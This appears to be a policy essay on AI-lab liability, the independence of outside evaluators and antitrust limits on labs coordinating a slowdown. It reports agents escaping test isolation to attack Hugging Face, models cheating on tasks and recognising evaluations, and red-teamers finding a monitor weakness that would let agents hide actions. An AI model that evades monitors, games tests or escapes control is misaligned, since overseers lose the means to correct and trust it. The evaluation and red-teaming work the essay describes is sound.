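The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to claim compensation for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective products, but the new one does not.

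However, only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not damage to property used only for business. If a swarm of agents crippled Europe's banks and factories, most of the damage would fall outside the directive, and victims would have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law. A European equivalent of Hugging Face would be in the same position. The lab could also argue that a model it was still testing internally had never been on the market.

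A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. Some critics of licensing maintain that researchers cannot yet tell how dangerous an AI model may become. If they are right, a lab might use the same argument to avoid paying damages.

### What Meta paid, and when

Thomas, reporting for Reuters, notes that Zuckerberg cited "significant" liability as a reason to trust the labs only weeks after Meta agreed to pay up to US$18 billion to settle claims that Facebook and Instagram addict children. The settlement is one of the best tests of his argument because it involves a rich company, a large harm and plaintiffs with many lawyers.

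The settlement did change the product. According to Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*, teenagers will be limited to a combined two hours a day on the two platforms unless a parent allows more. Most content will be unavailable to them from midnight to 6 am, and Meta will hide the number of likes by default. Meta can keep its personalised recommendations, which critics consider central to the problem.

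Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* puts the company's 2025 revenue at US$201 billion, so the settlement equals about 33 days' revenue, which Meta will pay over ten years. Its shares closed about 1% higher on the day of the settlement. According to Anadolu, four of the states had been expected to seek nearly US$200 billion in penalties. The penalties sought do not measure the harm, and because the settlement ended the trial without a verdict or an admission of wrongdoing, nobody knows how much of the harm Meta has paid for.

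Meta's settlement with US states shows how slowly liability can work. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal research from 2019 in which Meta's staff had found that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The states sued in 2023 and settled in 2026, and the last payment is due around 2036. The settlement also includes US$459 million for privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica, a scandal from the 2016 presidential campaign, as Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) reports. Some plaintiffs won sooner. New Mexico, which went to trial alone, won US$942 million earlier in 2026, and a Los Angeles jury awarded one young woman US$6 million. About 1,200 school districts are still suing.

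One term of the settlement is evidence against Zuckerberg's view that each company can act alone. Meta owes US$5.3 billion of the total only if TikTok and YouTube make comparable payments and, along with Snap, adopt similar protections for minors. Meta therefore agreed to pay more if its rivals had to follow the same rules. It may have delayed its Muse agent alone, but it evidently cared a lot about what its competitors did when safety measures could send teenagers to them.

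### Did the labs ask for a liability shield?

Everything so far assumes that the labs will remain liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the labs were asking for a "liability exemption", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Pringle reports that Bessent said on CNBC six days later that the labs had, in the same week, warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world and asked the government for a liability shield.

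Bessent named no firms, as CNA noted, but OpenAI's record gives him some support. In March 2025, Lehane (2025) asked the White House on OpenAI's behalf to give companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on the security of frontier models, meaning that federal law would override those rules. Lehane complained specifically of uncertainty from "state-based liability regimes" but did not propose immunity from every claim.

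A bill in Illinois went much further. OpenAI publicly backed it in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines a "critical harm" as one in which a frontier model causes or materially enables death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least US$1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting largely by itself in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would owe nothing for such a harm if it had:

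- not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- published a report on its assessments of the model.

The developer would write its own protocol. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's code for general-purpose AI or letting a federal agency test its models.

This exchange would give labs a reason to publish their safety plans and keep to them, and a reckless lab would still have to pay. But it would weaken liability for the gravest risks in particular, because a lab would owe nothing for ordinary carelessness once the damage was large enough. A lab whose carelessness led to US$900 million in damage could owe all of it, but could owe nothing if the damage reached US$1.1 billion. In the worked example, the company would no longer save money by taking the precaution against either accident, if its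 lawyers could present the decision to skip it as careless rather than reckless.

The bill has not become law, and the Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record. Illinois lawmakers passed a different bill, which requires outside audits from 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, as with the two earlier state laws on frontier AI, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, but they cannot sue a lab for breaking these laws.

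Bessent's account of September is less convincing. He told the committee that the labs wanted to slow down but were asking for "a waiver on liability". The waiver Amodei asked for that month concerned competition law, which suggests Bessent had confused the two kinds of waiver. He may know of private conversations. On the public record, one company asked for liability protection in 2025 and backed a broad shield in early 2026, but nothing shows the labs demanding such protection as a condition of slowing down.

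Some senators evidently do not share Huang's view that existing law is enough. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that members of both parties are pushing to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

### What would settle the matter

Part of the disagreement can be tested well before a disaster. Amodei has predicted what agents will be able to do by September 2027, and evaluators could check this on a sealed copy of a large network, with stronger isolation than OpenAI managed in July. If the best available agents could not build a lasting botnet there, his timetable was too short and the courts have more time than he thinks. If they could, it would be reckless to wait for a real botnet and sue afterwards.

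The pattern of accidents over the next year or two will also be useful evidence if labs have to report them. A long run of incidents with slowly rising costs would support Huang's view, particularly if each led to a payment and a repair, while a single jump from thousands of dollars to billions would support Amodei's. Labs now largely decide what to disclose, so a year with few reported accidents could mean that they had become safer or only that they had disclosed less.

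Insurers could supply the missing figure for W. If several offered a frontier lab US$100 billion of cover at a price it could afford, they would be betting their own capital that the risk was tolerable, and their conditions would show which safeguards they trusted. Labs could help by publishing how much cover they have and what it excludes. A court could also help by ruling on whether a lab must pay for harm its agents cause to third parties during an internal test.

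None of this would settle whether liability and competition can restrain the risk of extinction. There can be no earlier extinctions to show how courts respond, and no insurer could pay the claim. Huang's estimate of zero and Hubinger's of 10% lead to different policies on that risk. The threat of damages cannot make a lab act on Hubinger's estimate if its managers believe Huang's.

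## Whether outside evaluators can be independent and find what matters

The labs hold most of the records that would show whether accidents with AI agents are getting worse. Amodei, Altman, Zuckerberg and Huang all accept that outsiders should check at least some of the labs' work. People who rely on liability also have reason to want these checks, because courts can only punish documented carelessness. But evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill may publish less than they know, and even the most independent evaluators may get misleading results if a model recognises that it is being tested.

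### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

When a lab hires an outside tester, it picks the tester itself and often has to approve what the tester publishes.

Government institutes are further removed from the labs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, its American counterpart, are publicly funded and don't sell models. Their first joint test, in 2024, covered an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The institutes got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. However, Anthropic took part under a voluntary agreement, and neither institute can order a lab to hold a model back. The June freeze on Anthropic's models relied on export-control law instead.

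| | Testers hired by a lab | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Licensed private auditors (proposed) | CAISI and the UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them? | The lab | Anthropic | The government decides who qualifies | The government, with the lab's consent |
| Who pays? | Usually the lab | METR's donors | Depends on the law | Taxpayers |
| What may they see? | Usually a nearly finished model | Most of what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Depends on the law | What the lab agrees to share |
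| What may they publish? | Often only what the lab approves | Their findings, minus narrow redactions | Depends on the law | Reports without sensitive details |
| Can they stop a release? | No | No | The government could act on their findings | No |

Licensed private auditors, which Amodei proposed in June, would combine private expertise with public authority. But a licence only shows that a firm is qualified. If a lab can choose and pay its own auditor from among the licensed firms, every firm has a reason to be lenient. Four economists measured this effect in pollution audits in India.

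### The Gujarat trial

The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator in 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the economists changed four things:

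1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Those who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution. Factories in the reformed system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between factories, and the dirtiest factories made the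 largest cuts.

The economists introduced the four changes together, so the trial cannot show which had the most effect. But it is the best experimental evidence available on auditor independence, and parts of it would be fairly easy to apply to AI. Labs could pay into a common fund that someone else spends. A second team could rerun part of an evaluation on the same saved copy of a model. The rerun would also catch errors in the opposite direction from those in Gujarat, where auditors favoured the factories. An AI evaluator whose donors worry about AI might exaggerate a danger.

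Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations can examine a frontier lab, and a lab could reasonably object to being assigned a team that also worked for its closest rival. Measurement is a larger problem. An engineer can measure particulates with an instrument and compare the figure with a legal limit, but no instrument measures alignment, so two honest evaluators could examine the same model and disagree. The Gujarat regulator could also punish a factory, or even close it, based on an honest report. AI evaluators now report to the lab and sometimes to the public, and neither has to act on the report.

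### Six people inside Anthropic

Anthropic described its arrangements for embedded evaluation in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

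The most impressive part of the agreement is METR's right to publish reports on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto these reports and can only require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the missing text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This is a change in Anthropic's position, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published, for fear of leaking trade secrets.

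That fear explains why the architecture is off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* points out that evaluators may work for several labs. But Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those on other Anthropic projects. The labs have reason to worry, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

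No other evaluator at Anthropic has such good terms. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, which has the weakest right to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, one of the most dangerous subjects, in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. SecureBio could leave out technical details that might help someone build a weapon and still say whether it agrees with Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after this review.

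Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that the METR team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, but Krell notes that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure.

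METR has nevertheless kept publishing, with reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. When it reviewed part of the February report, METR (2026) released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion changed when Anthropic planned revisions. Other labs could easily adopt this practice.

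METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up also reached the public, and it worried many people in the field. But Amodei has been making much the same point in arguing for a slowdown, so Anthropic had little reason to suppress the estimate. A report that damaged Anthropic and helped its competitors would be a better test of METR's independence.

### Who pays METR

Sacks and other critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR's *Why donate?* says the organisation also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier labs or at their direction.

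METR's largest known gifts come from elsewhere. It received about US$17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it announced about US$71 million in further commitments over six months.

METR has ties to Anthropic, though they are mostly indirect. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became independent in December 2023. In 2022 the center received about US$1.5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's two chief executives, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

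None of this supports a claim that the labs fund METR, but METR's stated rules do not mention people who own shares in a lab without working there. METR could settle that part of the argument by refusing their donations too.

### What Accenture and Anthropic agreed

On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least US$1 billion in building capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture describes the same money more loosely as investment "in AI safety", which could include work for other clients. It also classes such expectations as forward-looking statements, which may turn out to be wrong. Some accounts describe the partnership as a five-year, US$1 billion contract, but neither company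 announced a contract of that size.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the Gujarat results are a good reason to worry about that. Anthropic itself says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

If Anthropic's whole US$1 billion went to Accenture, the firm would receive US$200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly US$70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that work. Its other business with Anthropic is a more serious conflict. In December 2025 the two companies created a joint business group to bring Claude to large firms, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Accenture would find it awkward to tell clients that Claude was unsafe while also selling it to them.

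On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They asked that evaluators:

- not belong to frontier AI companies or answer to them;
- have no other significant commercial business with them;
- accept no payment that depends on the findings.

Accenture appears not to meet the condition on other business. According to the public record, METR meets all three conditions, which may be why Anthropic has given it more access than it has given Accenture.

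### OpenAI's evaluators, from July to November

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an outside team can learn on a lab's terms, and how much those terms can exclude. OpenAI set the dates the team could examine, and the scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, the second time to give it a fuller set of transcripts after the team pointed out gaps.

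METR took no payment but used about US$400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It let the team quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, although the private report contained more than 100. The team says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

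To their credit, the investigators disclose in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but the disclosure shows that an evaluator who takes no money from a lab can still depend on it for access. Labs could not exert this kind of pressure if they had no legal right to refuse an investigation.

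METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had similar weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and each could have withdrawn at any point for any reason. They could also remove non-public information, and METR told readers about a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant.

Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood also tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary, but the researchers could not independently say what OpenAI had redacted from the summary. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness in its production safeguards,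 but the researchers have not verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it called embedded assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
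- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of unreleased models. That is far more than an ordinary outside tester sees, but well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve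 OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but the most valuable thing an employee could tell an assessor is often something management would prefer not to confirm.

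thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. METR had asked for a broader study that would have included internal incidents. That omission matters more because California sued OpenAI that same week, and its attorney general claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". thezvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than US$5 billion. Goodfire declined, but a company that has received one such offer may expect another.

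Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why Altman's promise had not settled the matter, and none had a good answer. Because he was fired, Balesni is not a neutral witness. thezvi says the three were ostensibly fired for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, which could make the remaining staff wary of assessors whatever the agreements allow.

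OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the approved list. One advantage of the narrow assignments is that readers will be able to tell whether the assessors completed them. Apollo has promised to list any questions it could not answer.

### What the tests can measure

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that test results can be hard to interpret even when the lab cooperates. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

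Neither figure is obviously right, because a model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it without cheating. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 100 hours, for example, officials would have to decide how to score cheating before they could say whether the law covered GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test transcripts and ordinary conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so a clean result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

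This is one of evaluators' main reasons for wanting to work inside the labs. Apollo will examine records of training and everyday internal use, when a model has less reason to suspect a test. Goodfire's method does not rely on the model's behaviour. The Decoder reported that, after the July attack, METR asked that investigators be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also wants labs to remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR's own time on OpenAI's premises involved much less than this.

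Outside evaluators have been most convincing when they attack safeguards. A METR researcher spent three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring systems earlier in 2026 and, as at OpenAI, found weaknesses the company had not known about. This work is easier to judge than an estimate of how dangerous a model is, because it is clear whether an attack gets past the monitor. It also partly answers the argument that nobody yet knows how to assess frontier models, since evaluators can show that a particular protection does not work even if they cannot certify that a model is safe.

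### Tests that cause harm

Outside testing can cause accidents. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, ran tests during which models from Meta and Google entered other companies' systems. Failures like OpenAI's in July are therefore not limited to labs that test their own models. An independent tester may judge the results more objectively but be no better at keeping an agent off the internet.

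If every lab had to admit several evaluators, more people would run dangerous tests in more places. Evaluators could use the labs' isolated systems, but they would depend on isolation that has already failed. A safer rule would require a separate team to try to break out of the test environment before any agent is placed in it. Evaluators should also have to report their own accidents, since a testing company that wants to keep its clients has the same reason as a lab to keep accidents quiet.

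### What would count as success

Evaluators can prove their independence by publishing something that costs a lab money. If Apollo reported that OpenAI's training had rewarded deception, and OpenAI delayed a product but still renewed the agreement, much of the suspicion about the scheme would be hard to sustain. If OpenAI ended the agreement instead, critics would have good reason for their suspicion. Fixing a reported weakness would also be useful evidence, provided that the evaluators who found it could return to check that it was gone.

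The California lawsuit may provide another test of outside evaluators, because it could reveal internal incidents, including some in systems they had examined. Anyone could then compare the court record with the evaluators' reports to see what the evaluators had missed or left out.

Evaluators' competence is easier to measure than their independence. A third party could hide invented incidents in a lab's records, such as a transcript of an agent breaking into another company, and count how many the evaluators found. The lab should not plant the incidents itself, because it could make them easy to find.

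Two teams could also search the same records separately, and the overlap between their lists would show roughly how much they had both missed. Suppose team A finds 20 faults and team B finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Team B found half of team A's faults, so if it found half of all faults, then

total faults = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different faults between them, so about 5 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, but if a model's behavior conceals a fault from one team, it will probably conceal it from the other too, so the true total could be much higher than 30.

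## Whom common rules would favour

A law that made every lab admit evaluators would change little at Anthropic, which already has them, but rivals would have to spend time and money on it. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Amodei's whole September plan. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but notes that the government would be making other labs do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Smaller companies and supporters of open models go further and say that the market leaders are writing rules to keep everyone else out.

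### Cohere and the rating agencies

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, answered Amodei the next day in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He accepts that AI needs guardrails and that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecoms networks and defence ministries. But he objects to a few Silicon Valley companies defining safety standards for the world while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

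Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings, so it gave three agencies official status, but it never published criteria for other firms to earn it. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three official agencies, and they went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. The second precedent is a European antitrust exemption from 1985. Carmakers had argued that modern vehicles were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them.

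SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would certify auditors, so the rating agencies are a good warning for it. The closed list of agencies was only part of the problem. Congress created an open registration process in 2006, yet the same three agencies still account for more than nine-tenths of outstanding ratings. Publishing SAFA's criteria would therefore help, but it might not bring in many new auditors.

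Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that Gomez wants solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry. His position is closer to Amodei's November outline than the word "cartel" suggests, since Amodei also wants the law to set the limits.

Cohere can gain from its rivals' troubles. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* reports that when the US government blocked Anthropic's models in June, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, described a "huge number" of enquiries from businesses that wanted other suppliers. Many governments enquired too. The episode shows that a government's power to block models doesn't always protect the market leaders.

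### Why an industry might want to be regulated

Gomez's suspicion fits a general theory in economics. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that raises prices slightly costs each customer little, so few fight it, while the handful of companies that gain have a strong reason to lobby for it. People now call the result regulatory capture.

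Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the government: subsidies, control over new entrants, limits on substitute products, and help with fixing prices. American airlines had obtained control over new entrants. The federal board that licensed them had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Butter producers wanted limits on a substitute, margarine.

Requiring a licence to train frontier models could keep out new entrants, and closed labs might like to restrict openly released models, which are a substitute for their own. A joint slowdown would have much of the same effect as price-fixing. The American Conservative's opinion piece *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* explains that labs spend enormous sums on training because they fear a rival will overtake them, and that if they all slowed down together, they could cut that spending without fear of being overtaken.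 OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter of 2026 despite record revenue.

The same piece compares embedded evaluators to the published rates that American railways once used. The railways had agreed to keep prices high, but individual companies secretly gave discounts. Publishing the rates exposed the discounts, so nobody could cheat. Amodei himself calls evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment.

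The comparison is clever but proves less than it seems to, because an arms-control treaty needs inspectors for the same reason. A means of catching cheats shows that the parties want the agreement to hold, but not whether it is good for anyone else.

### Models that anyone can download

In late July, Huang led a letter supporting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that Cohere signed it. Meta, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX also signed, and OpenAI joined later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. Anthropic did not sign the letter.

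Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. But two of SAFA's three founders also signed, so the industry does not divide neatly into leaders with closed models and challengers with open ones.

A safety rule could prevent the release of open models without mentioning them. Suppose the law lets developers release a powerful model only if its safeguards match its capabilities, as Amodei proposes. The developer of a closed model can filter what users ask, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open model can do none of this once people have copied the weights, and users can remove many of the safeguards by training the model further. An open model might therefore fail the test when an equally capable closed model would pass.

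This would hurt start-ups that the law exempted. A company with ten employees would not need a licence, but it might build its product on a free model from Meta or Alibaba. If those firms could no longer release their models, it would have to rent a closed one. Thresholds based on a developer's size do not help, because the developers of the strongest open models are often very large.

Open models have safety uses too. The American Conservative reported that, after the July attack, Anthropic's guardrails blocked Hugging Face from using Claude to analyse what the agents had done. Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead.

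In his reply to the letter, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". That narrows the dispute to the dangerous ones. A developer could not recall an open-weight model that could help someone make a pathogen, so treating it more strictly than a closed model would be sensible, even though a closed lab would profit. The open-model companies have a stronger case about who decides which capabilities count as "dangerous". If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set that threshold through SAFA, they would be deciding when their cheapest competitors had to stop.

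### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

American competition law could apply to an agreement among the labs. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Companies that break it face fines of up to US$100 million, managers can go to prison for up to ten years, and people who lost money can sue for three times their loss.

1. **Was there an agreement?** A lab that slows down by itself has not broken section 1, even if its rivals later do the same. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour is not enough if each company may have been acting independently.
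2. **What kind of agreement was it?** Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those in which rivals fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the effects, under what lawyers call the rule of reason.
3. **Did it do more harm than good?** Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff has to show harm to competition. The companies can then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved it with a milder agreement.

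Sharing a safety finding usually passes this test. If OpenAI tells Google how its agents escaped from a test environment, neither company has promised to sell less or charge more. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Several experts pointed to such a statement in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

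Technical standards are also usually defensible, because common tests help customers compare products. But companies can misuse a standard to shut out a rival. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire-safety code, so they packed the standards association's annual meeting with new members, who voted the plastic product down. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could be liable. A vote within SAFA to refuse approval to open models would raise the same question of liability, unless good evidence showed that the models were dangerous.

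An agreement to limit the pace of development is riskier because it restricts what customers get. The labs would say that the restriction makes the product safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an association could not defend its rule by claiming that competition was dangerous. Amodei's case for joint pacing depends on a claim close to the society's, that competition is dangerous.

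| What labs might agree to do | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a flaw or an attack | Low | Nobody promises to sell less or charge more |
| Use the same tests for dangerous capabilities | Usually low | The tests help customers, unless they shut out rivals without good evidence |
| Exchange release dates, prices or training plans | Considerable | Rivals can use the information to compete less |
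| Delay training or cap capabilities | High | The agreement directly limits what customers get |
| Ask Congress to make everyone wait | Low | The law protects lobbying, even by competitors acting together |

The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, makes much the same distinction. It told the antitrust agencies in 2026 that the central question is whether a collaboration restricts output, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation, and that it matters much less whether competitors coordinate "in some formal sense".

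### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions, and they want to represent paying customers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but do object to what their complaint calls the "shortcut" of collective restraint.

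Their evidence of an agreement is mostly public. It consists largely of the lab employees' open letter from July and the endorsements that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave Amodei's September essay the day it appeared.

This evidence looks weak for the first step. "I agree with Dario" is an opinion, and none of the endorsements named a model, a date or a limit. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they received less than they would have without an agreement, but both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing leading models during the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. Altman and Brockman's November proposal would need a written pact with capability limits, which would give a later plaintiff much better evidence.

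### The waiver

Amodei saw the problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman did not think it was necessary to wait for a waiver.

They may both be right. The labs can talk about safety and write standards under existing law, and Miller, an antitrust lawyer, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for this than the debate over a waiver suggests. But neither existing law nor a waiver that covered only "conversations" would protect a joint cap on capabilities. If Amodei wants the labs to agree on speed limits among themselves, he needs a much broader exemption than the one he described.

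Protection from antitrust suits also depends on who grants it. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue, but this would not stop their customers from suing. Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices said that the government had known and approved, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House has reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves, but they should not assume that this protects them.

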